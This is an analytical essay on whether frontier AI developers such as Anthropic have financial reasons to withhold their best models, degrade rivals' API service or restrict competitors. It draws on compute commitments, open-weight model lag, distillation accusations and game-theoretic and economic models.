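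Future bills are much larger. Anthropic left its total commitments blank in October and put them at $895.4 billion in the first amendment, almost all for compute and infrastructure. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, and much of the rest runs as late as 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes deals with no fixed amount, under which Anthropic expects to pay perhaps another $150 billion to $175 billion.

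Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these contracts. According to the October figures, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion of capacity a month, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

A fixed contract for chips gives a developer a reason to sell hours it would otherwise leave idle, but the contract alone gives it no reason to prefer customers to research. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and a customer will pay $2. Before signing the contract, the developer would turn that customer away. Once it has to pay the $3 anyway, earning $2 is better than leaving the chip idle. But if an hour of research on the chip is worth $5 to the developer, research is still the better use.

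A developer short of cash has a reason to give the API more computing power, because customers pay within weeks, while research may take years to pay off, and suppliers such as Amazon must be paid in cash. If the developer values $1 today as much as $1.50 from research later, the API's share in the example with R at 30 rises from 10% to 19% and research's falls from 87% to 75%.

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in bills due in the next twelve months. The company expects to keep growing. Without sales, it would have to pay those bills from savings or new investment.

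### When investors might pay instead

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June. Its stock-market listing in November and a private sale of shares to business partners together raised $107.3 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. About $2 billion of that went to the co-founders for shares they sold. The banks then bought another 147 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $12 billion.

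That adds up to roughly $250 billion, before subtracting fees and the company's spending since June. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered. If the company paid $70.7 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second, it could probably last two years without selling anything, though it would also have to pay its staff and smaller suppliers.

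Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble stopping it. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders can still sell their shares and refuse to buy new ones, which would matter when the savings ran out.

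Demand for shares in the listing was nearly seven times the supply, but those investors were buying a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, which Yeni Şafak links partly to a drop in quarterly growth from 145% to 45%. The same investors seem unlikely to welcome a fall in sales to zero without strong evidence of something better.

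Investors do fund research companies with little or nothing to sell, though on a far smaller scale. The Information lists three young companies that use AI to improve AI or design its chips: Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million, Ricursive ($300 million) and Inherent ($50 million). Their combined $1 billion would cover about five days of Anthropic's bills over the next year.

A developer would have a better chance of raising the money if its model was clearly ahead, it needed only a year or two, and its own products still brought in cash. A wealthy owner would help even more. Google could pay for a withheld model out of its advertising and cloud income, whereas Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. If Google built AGI first, losing API revenue would therefore put much less pressure on it to sell access.

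### How much of the research AI already does

The best reason for a developer to accept these losses is that its model might speed up building a better one. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", which Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* explains as AI systems designing, training, testing and improving their own successors. A model that speeds up research makes each research hour worth more, which raises R. If the next model speeds it up again, an hour of research today may be worth much more than an hour next year, when rivals have similar help.

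Part of this seems to have happened at Anthropic. In June 2026, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Those figures measure code, and research involves much more than writing code. Suppose a ten-week project has four weeks of programming and six weeks of choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If programming becomes eight times as fast, the project still takes six and a half weeks, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. Some of the extra code may also have been unnecessary. Anthropic was selling Claude to programmers and preparing to sell shares when it published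 these numbers.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to measure finished research, not just the amount of code written.

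*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic's research institute, says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people and that reaching that point "is not inevitable". But in the November amendment, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

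So far the faster coding hasn't given Anthropic a clear lead over its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models. AI could still have sped up research at both companies, since OpenAI's researchers have it too. But the lack of a clear lead suggests that AI's help isn't yet valuable enough, for one developer alone, to justify giving up $17 billion of revenue a quarter.

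Faster programming may also make the compute shortage worse. A team that goes from coding two experiments a month to coding ten needs enough chips to run all ten, as well as the model that writes the code. If AI takes over more of the research, those experiments will compete for compute with the developer's own products as well as with its API customers.

### The release decisions in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a company that acts on the research motive. OpenBrain, a fictional American developer that leads the industry, releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026, a model ten times cheaper than its Agent-1. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which can triple the pace at which its researchers improve their algorithms, and it keeps that model to itself. OpenBrain says Agent-2 is too dangerous to release,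 but its real reason in the scenario is that it wants to concentrate on research.

By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a better programmer than any human, and again keeps it for internal use. In July, other American companies release models that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper to run and still better than its rivals' models.

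OpenBrain therefore withholds its best models for months while still selling access to AI. This matches the worked example fairly well. As long as research is the most valuable use of computing power, customers get little of the new model's time, and a small, cheap version later brings in revenue without using many chips. It also fits Anthropic's accounts, because a company with similar costs would need something to sell while it withheld its best models.

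AI 2027 describes what might happen to software markets if the leading company's main interest is research. After Agent-3-mini comes out, start-ups appear in almost every white-collar profession, promising to transform it with AI. OpenBrain, the leading company, sells them this weaker model and uses Agent-3 to build Agent-4. The scenario is a forecast told as a story, so it isn't evidence that a real developer would do the same. It also assumes that AI speeds up research a great deal, which the code counts don't establish.

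## How long a lead lasts against rivals and copies

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals need about six months to nearly match the model it withheld in January. In that time, a company that wants to take over software markets must build products, sell them and help customers move their data and staff over, before someone else offers a model that lets the old suppliers catch up.

Suppose a developer with a six-month lead spends two months building a payroll program. Suppose also that employers buy payroll software on one-year contracts, which end evenly through the year. In the remaining four months, a third of the contracts come up for renewal. If the developer wins half of them, it has about 17% of the market when its lead runs out. With three-year contracts, it would have about 6%. An 18-month lead would leave 16 months for selling, enough for every one-year contract to come up for renewal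 at least once.

The lead starts when the developer has a working model, which can be long before the public hears of it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A developer could spend those seven months building products.

Some customers also stay after the lead ends. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives leads on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) a half-life of 6 to 12 months but says that the cost of switching doesn't fade in the same way. Its example is Claude Code, which companies have built into the systems that test and release their software. A short lead can therefore bring lasting customers if it is long enough to win them. But Anthropic won those customers while still selling models to Cursor.

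### Kantrowitz's rule

In a July 2026 essay in Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz advised AI developers to sell access to their models when they are far ahead and to consider keeping their best model to themselves when they are only slightly ahead. If several developers are about level, he advised them to sell products built on their models. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were only slightly ahead.

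The rule fits badly with the full prediction. Kantrowitz advises a company that builds AGI well before anyone else to sell access. He recommends withholding it only when the lead is narrow, which is when the company has the least time to take over markets. The rule supports the full prediction only if the lead is narrow enough to make withholding worthwhile and long enough to win customers in many sectors.

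His advice for a long lead may be wrong. A high price per token brings in a lot from a chat assistant that calls the model all day, but little from a company that uses the model once to write a program. The developer can also sell one model while withholding another. If its newest model is 18 months ahead of its rivals' and its previous one is 10 months ahead, it can keep the newest for itself and sell the older one at a monopoly price, because customers have no better alternative. A long lead therefore reduces the revenue the developer gives up by withholding its newest model, which the rule leaves out.

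When several developers have equally capable models, competition pushes the price of access towards the cost of running them. Products stay more profitable because their customers are slower to switch. This gives a developer a good reason to build products but no reason to close its API, since a customer it refuses will buy the same thing from a rival.

If a company with a narrow lead withholds its newest model, the one it sells will be only about as good as its competitors' models. The premium for being slightly ahead can be large. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

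A developer that earns an extra $1 billion a month by selling the best model would give up $3 billion by withholding it through a three-month lead. To profit from withholding it, the developer would have to win product customers who bring in more than $3 billion of profit over time and who would otherwise have gone to application companies using the same model. That is possible in a market like coding tools, where Anthropic has already earned billions, but hard to imagine in a small market like bookkeeping software for bakeries.

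So far, developers with narrow leads have mostly released models more often rather than withholding them. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off in 2025, compared with every 120 days before that, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The weakened Fable 5 is a partial exception.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 held it for the next-longest time, a little over three months. Since February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

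A company probably stays ahead for longer than seven weeks, since a model can lose first place to its own maker's next one. But the leading companies seem to advance at about the same time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates both to April 2026.

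A rival developer might also withhold its AGI, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. If Anthropic closed its API, application companies could switch to the best open-weight model the same day.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, gives a lag of about three months in October 2025 and, in September 2026, about seven months on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

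*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

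The lag is longer for hacking ability. In May Dario Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Amodei's estimate has held up better on hacking itself. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model in October matched the hacking ability of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's estimate is slightly shorter, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

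| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | Hacking | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, research and office work | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
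| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Cloutier and colleagues think the time to catch up halves with each generation of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first model built for step-by-step reasoning. They took 4.8 and 6 months to match the first two models of the next generation, and only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5.

The gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to them and American developers have made their models harder to copy. On the index it uses, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47.

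Public scores can also understate a lead. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They estimate that Anthropic had Mythos for 114 days before releasing Fable, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February. If open models then take another four months to catch up, the developer is ahead for nearly eight months in total. In the payroll example, that is long enough to win about a quarter of the market.

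### What happens to the price of waiting

A model also loses sale value while its developer keeps it to itself. According to Morningstar figures reported by TechCentral.ie, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026, halving about every four months. At that rate, a developer that waited a year before selling its first AGI would get about a seventh of the original price.

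Part of that fall comes from cheaper ways of running models, so the developer's profit wouldn't fall by the same proportion. Prices for the newest models also fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance. But competition has clearly played a part. In July OpenAI began selling one of its top models at a fifth of the earlier price, according to Yeni Şafak, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

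Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that if several developers reach AGI at roughly the same time, competition will push its price down to the cost of running it. Most of the benefit will then go to users, such as drug companies that find better drugs. He assumes that running costs are close to zero, which isn't true while chips are scarce. A developer with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. But his broader point requires only a second seller, not near-zero running costs.

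### Would rivals all hold back?

Several developers might have AGI and still not sell it. A thought experiment from an AI forum shows how. Setting up access costs $10 million, which pays for the API, the manuals and a team that watches for misuse. A developer that is the only seller takes in $100 million. If two or more sell, competition drives the price down to running costs, and each of them loses its $10 million. With two developers, the profits in millions of dollars are:

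| | B holds back | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 90 |
| A sells | A: 90, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Each developer has a reason to hold back, because it might pay $10 million to enter a market where nobody makes money. But if neither sells, either one can earn $90 million by starting to sell, so an outcome where both hold back is unstable.

If the two must decide without knowing each other's plans, they are in equilibrium when selling and holding back pay the same on average. This happens when each has a 90% chance of selling, since 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The chance that neither sells is then 1%. With five developers, each has about a 44% chance of selling, and the chance that nobody sells is only about 6%.

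Repeating the game could help them hold back, because they can threaten to start selling as soon as one of them does. The threat is weak with these numbers because holding back earns nothing, so a defector is better off even if it makes $90 million once and nothing afterwards. To deter it, rivals would have to respond before it recovered its $10 million, which takes about five weeks at $100 million a year, and each would have to spend $10 million to do so.

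The threat is a stronger deterrent if developers earn something by holding back. Suppose each developer makes $20 million a year from its own products as long as nobody sells access. Selling access brings in $90 million but costs the developer $20 million a year afterwards, so it is profitable if the truce would otherwise have lasted less than another four and a half years. Models go out of date in months and new competitors keep appearing, so counting on a truce that long would be risky.

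The example also understates how profitable selling can be under competition. Anthropic has close rivals, and its sales still bring in far more than they cost. If competing sellers took in even $11 million each, selling would pay no matter what the others did. The first seller may also keep many of its customers after rivals arrive, as ChatGPT did once Claude was about as good. Today's developers already have APIs, so they have already paid most of the set-up cost. A company that publishes its weights for other reasons would also end the truce, even if it earned nothing from the model.

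### Distillation as a reason to withhold

Selling access to a model can shorten its owner's lead, because rivals can distill it by training their own models on its outputs. A rival that wants to copy a skill such as fixing software bugs can collect the model's fixes, test them and train on the ones that work. Its own model then learns from solutions it would otherwise have had to find by expensive trial and error.

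Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If replies averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would cost $1.6 million at the current output price of Claude Fable 5.1, a small fraction of the billions Anthropic spends on compute.

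Copying can also start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company that also trains AI models. In a letter to the US Senate's banking committee, Anthropic said that Alibaba had "brazenly" and "illicitly" tried to extract its models' capabilities, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude*. Alibaba then barred its employees from using Anthropic's tools at work from 10 July, citing possible security vulnerabilities.

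These allegations come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses and wants the government to act against them. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

A developer doesn't need to stop all distillation, which may well be "basically impossible", as a former Anthropic researcher told The Information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This evidence is early and comes from Anthropic itself, but if it holds up, a campaign that would have collected 16 million exchanges would get between 160,000 and 1.6 million. That could still be enough to copy a narrow skill, but the copy would have much less of the model's general ability. Better defences therefore weaken the case for closing the API.

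Closing the API would stop rivals from using it to collect the best model's replies. They could still distil another developer's model, hire people who know how the withheld model works, or rediscover its methods. They could also buy the developer's products. A coding tool shows its subscribers much the same output as an API would, but a payroll program reveals less, because customers see the payslips but not the work that went into the program.

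Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese developers also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. Distillation mainly helps them close the last, expensive part of the gap to the frontier, which may be hard to close without it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

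In the estimate from Tom's Hardware, a lag of three to six months grows to nine months, so a developer could gain roughly three to six months. Part of that gain would come from the chip rules. The gain would presumably be much smaller against OpenAI or Google, since they reach the frontier with their own research.

### Whether AGI would lengthen its owner's lead

These figures come from a period when people did most of the research. The main argument against relying on them is that AGI could do the research itself. Its owner would then improve its model faster than anyone else and might never lose the lead. Dubach calls this "escape velocity" and doubts it would happen, because leads so far have lasted only months.

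AGI doesn't lengthen a developer's lead if its rival later gets the same speedup. If a developer reaches AGI four months before its rival, and AGI makes research three times as fast, the developer will have made as much progress as used to take 12 months by the time the rival gets there. But the rival then has AGI too, so it makes the same progress in four months and is still four months behind.

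The gap between the two models is now three times as large. That could matter a great deal in software markets, because for those four months the developer's products would run on a model that is ahead by what used to be a year of progress. A rival's customers would notice the difference, but the developer would still have only four months to win them over.

The lead itself would grow if the rival sped up less than the leader did at the same stage, which might happen if the rival had fewer chips for experiments. If AGI made the rival's research only 1.5 times as fast, the rival would need eight months to make the same progress, and the lead would double. The lead could also grow if rivals had been keeping up partly by copying the leader's best model and the leader stopped selling it. In that case, withholding the model would work best against rivals that depended on copying it.

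The speed-up would also have to be large, and the evidence for that is still incomplete. In October, agents at OpenAI completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The developer would have to keep its discoveries secret while hundreds of employees worked with them. It would also need spare compute to serve new customers, although the speed-up would make research the most valuable use of its chips.

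Anthropic and OpenAI have far more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu, but no comparable advantage over Google. If AGI does lengthen leads, it seems more likely to put a few well-funded developers ahead of everyone else than to put one ahead of all the others. Application companies could then still buy access, as long as at least one of those developers was willing to sell.

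## Selling competitors a weaker or restricted version

A developer that keeps its API open can still disadvantage the application companies that use it. It can answer requests from its own coding tool in one second and requests from a competing tool in three. It can let its own tool read a whole project at once but limit the competing tool to a few files at a time. It can sell last year's model while using this year's itself, or forbid customers by contract from competing with it. Customers who accept these terms keep paying, so the developer loses less revenue than it would by closing the API.

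Worse service is also harder to detect than a refusal. If replies become slow, an application company can't easily tell whether the developer is favouring its own product or has run short of chips.

A company can also restrict some uses of its models and not others. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a plan it dropped in December. Cursor's users could still have used OpenAI's models for chat by paying OpenAI directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, but Cursor's autocomplete and background agents would have stopped working under that arrangement.

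### When worse service pays

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when a developer gains by giving its competitors worse service than its own product gets. In this working paper, one developer sells access to several application companies and also sells an application of its own. They act in this order:

1. The developer sets the price of access, the quality of service for its own application and the quality of service for its competitors.
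2. The application companies see these terms and decide whether to use the developer's model.
3. Those that use it decide how much effort to put into their applications and what to charge.
4. Customers choose an application.

Service quality, q, runs from 0 to 1 and covers speed, reliability, features and how much text the model accepts. The quality of the finished application is αq + (1 − α)e, where e is the company's own effort and α is the share of quality that depends on the service.

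Suppose α is 0.6 and two companies each put in effort of 0.5. If one gets service of 0.9 and the other 0.7, their applications have a quality of 0.74 and 0.62. To catch up, the second company would have to raise its effort to 0.8, which would cost about two and a half times as much because the cost of effort rises with its square. In Besanson's equations, the second company instead lowers its effort, because worse service leaves it with fewer customers and each improvement earns less.

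The developer gives its competitors worse service than its own application when

α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the service it gets | 0.6 |
| m | The developer's margin on each customer of its own application | 0.5 |
| s_U | Market share of the developer's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each competitor | 0.1 |
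| p | What each competitor pays for access | 0.1624 |
| ρ | Chance that a competitor uses the developer's model | 0.5 |
| η | Percentage change in that chance when service changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of service for competitors | 0.7 |

The left side is what the developer's application gains from a wider gap in service. The right side is the API revenue the developer risks losing, because some competitors leave when their service gets worse.

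The parameter γ sets how quickly the cost of good service rises. If γ is 0.07 and market shares stay fixed, the developer improves its own application's service until a further improvement costs as much as it brings in, which happens at α·m·s_U·(1 − s_U)/γ = 0.063/0.07 = 0.9.

Better service for competitors keeps more of them paying, which is worth p·ρ·η/q = 0.0406/0.7 = 0.058 to the developer. It also takes customers away from the developer's own application, which costs α·m·s_U·s = 0.009. The remaining 0.049 equals the cost of improving the service a little more, γq = 0.07 × 0.7, so the developer stops at q = 0.7. The condition holds because 0.072 is greater than 0.058, and the gap in service is 0.2.

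If the application companies could change suppliers more easily, so that η rose from 0.5 to about 0.8, p·ρ·η would rise from 0.0406 to 0.0648. The developer would then raise its competitors' service to 0.9, closing the gap. If each competitor instead paid 60% more and none left over the price, the effect would be the same. A developer therefore has the most reason to treat a competitor well when that competitor pays a lot and could easily leave.

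Most of the gap in the example exists because good service costs money and competitors bring in less money than the developer's own application does. If the developer gained nothing by weakening competitors, the 0.009 would drop out and the developer would set their service at about 0.76, still 0.14 below its own. Only the remaining 0.06 of the gap is foreclosure in the economists' sense. Faster service for a developer's own tool is therefore weak evidence that the developer wants to weaken anyone.

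### After customers are locked in

Besanson also considers a developer that treats application companies well until they depend on it. Suppose a tax-software company earns $10 million a year with good service. It would earn $9 million on another developer's model, but switching would cost $2 million. Switching would therefore leave the company with $7 million over one year, so the developer can worsen the service until the company earns only that much without giving it a reason to leave.

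A company that expects to get a weaker or restricted version may never build on the developer's model, even if that model is the best fit. So the strategy works best on customers who don't expect it, and a developer can use it only once before others become wary.

In early 2026, some developers suspected something similar. They complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse before Anthropic released its successor, and some guessed that Anthropic had moved compute to its Mythos model. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage during a training run would look the same from outside. That explanation is at least plausible, given how scarce compute was at Anthropic.

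Sending identical requests through a developer's own product and its API at the same time, for months, could show whether competitors get a weaker version. The test would compare speed, errors and the amount of text each accepts. Even then, the developer's product may be faster for a legitimate reason, such as how it stores earlier answers or searches for information. In April 2026, Besanson knew of no systematic public measurements and no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment.

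### Reserving the best model

A developer can also serve all customers equally well on the models it sells but reserve its best model for itself and a few partners. Besanson analyses this separately, using two numbers. The tier gap is the difference in ability between the reserved model and the best model on general sale, divided by the reserved model's ability. If the reserved model scores 80 on a test and the best one on general sale scores 60, the gap is 0.25. Exclusivity is the share of paying customers who can't use the reserved model.

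The developer gains more from weakening its competitors as either number rises, provided the other is above zero. It gets no advantage from a far better model that everyone can buy, or from an exclusive model that is no better than the one on sale.

Besanson's main example is Claude Mythos Preview. About 12 partners could use it in April 2026, and he estimates that it was ahead of Opus 4.7, which was then on general sale, by 0.25 to 0.40 in hacking ability. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. It would be strange for a company trying to weaken its competitors to include them, although Anthropic also depends on both for computing power. Anthropic said it restricted access for safety reasons.

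Besanson argues that a reserved model gives a developer a longer-lasting advantage than faster service does, because competitors can match faster service but can't use the reserved model until the developer releases it. This is true if there is only one supplier, but with several, the advantage shrinks as soon as another developer sells a comparable model. Developers have usually taken months to do so.

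His result also covers only what the developer gains by weakening competitors, not the revenue it gives up by reserving its best model. So the result helps explain why a developer might be tempted to do this, but it doesn't show whether doing so would be profitable.

### How far to trust the equations

Besanson's biggest simplification is to assume a single supplier. His η covers every way a competitor might respond to bad service, including closing down, changing suppliers and sending only some of its requests elsewhere. He expects less foreclosure where software can easily route requests to different models, as Cursor's does. His assumption is closer to the situation just after the first AGI than to the market in late 2026. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long been an Anthropic customer, worries that a single winner could "push around and stomp their customers", according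 to The Decoder.

In Besanson's equations, each competitor also pays a fixed amount for access, however many customers it has. Real developers mostly charge by the token, so they lose API revenue whenever a customer leaves a competing application for theirs. If the developer earns 0.5 on its own customer, but a competitor would have paid it 0.2 for tokens to serve the same person, winning that customer is worth only 0.3. The equations therefore overstate the incentive to worsen service to competing chat assistants, but are more realistic for software that rarely calls the model, such as a payroll program.

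The estimates for real companies are less reliable than the general argument. Besanson puts the gap in service at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. He calls these figures illustrative, and several inputs are his own judgement. The Google figure also doesn't follow from its inputs. With α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1, the formula gives a service level of at most 0.08 for Google's own application, whatever its market share. Service can't fall below zero, so competitors can't receive 0.27 less than that.

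His reason for Anthropic's low figure still makes sense. About 80% of its revenue came from its API and business customers, so it would have risked a lot to help a small consumer business. He thinks coding tools need closer watching because Claude Code competes with products that run on the same API.

### Contracts that forbid competing

A company can restrict a customer by contract without changing the service. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's go further and forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service.

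A ban on competing products could cover far more companies than a ban on training competing models, which mainly protects a developer against distillation. The number covered could also grow each time the developer launches a product. A payroll company that uses Claude doesn't compete with Anthropic today, but it would if Anthropic started selling payroll software.

Anthropic has sold Claude to Cursor for as long as it has sold Claude Code, so it doesn't enforce such a ban against every competitor. But even a rarely enforced ban lets the developer choose which competitors to cut off.

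Large customers often negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes a clause that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor if Cursor changed owners. Such a clause lets a developer supply an independent application company without promising to supply a rival that buys it.

### Cut-offs aimed at rival developers

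The cut-offs in 2025 and early 2026 fit distrust of rival AI developers better than an attempt to weaken competing applications. A developer trying to weaken those applications would have reason to restrict independent companies like Cursor for as long as they competed with it. A developer that distrusted a rival would restrict that rival and any company it owned, and might restore access if the company changed owners or the rival accepted safeguards.

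In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf made a coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly close to buying the company for about $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers.

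OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought what was left of the company, and Windsurf's users got Claude back. Devin and Windsurf both competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a competing coding tool if OpenAI didn't own it.

By early August 2025 Anthropic had also ended OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and model comparisons. OpenAI trains frontier models itself, so this case had little to do with application companies.

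In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic had begun enforcing a policy against its major competitors. This explanation is second-hand and comes from the companies affected, not from Anthropic. Wu expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding tools.

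The xAI case separates the two motives unusually well. Anthropic blocked engineers at xAI, a rival developer, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. But it kept supplying Cursor itself, even though Cursor competed with Claude Code for customers. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to help Claude Code, it would have had more reason to cut off Cursor.

### The weakened Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of work rather than for a named company, which makes this case harder to classify. According to The Decoder, the official aim was to stop foreign adversaries and rival AI developers from using Anthropic's models to improve their own technology. Application companies worried that Anthropic might next restrict even basic features of AI-powered applications.

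The restriction on building AI software or hardware could apply only to rivals training frontier models, or it could also cover a small company adding a chat assistant to its bakery software. If only rivals got the weaker model, that would be consistent with the seller distrusting them. If the bakery-software company got it too, the seller is more likely to have wanted to shut competitors out of the market. The descriptions published so far are too vague to show how broadly the restriction applied.

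Anthropic didn't tell customers at first. It may have had a defensible reason, because someone copying a model will look for a way around a restriction they know about. But honest customers could have spent days looking for a fault in their own code. Secrecy also removes the second step in Besanson's sequence, in which companies see the quality of service before deciding to buy. A developer that hides the weakening can keep charging those companies until they find out.

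Anthropic later dropped the secrecy and promised to notify customers, but it kept the restriction. Customers could then send those requests to another developer, so Anthropic stands to lose more business by weakening the model.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The deal meant that Cursor, which bought models from OpenAI, would belong to one of OpenAI's direct rivals.

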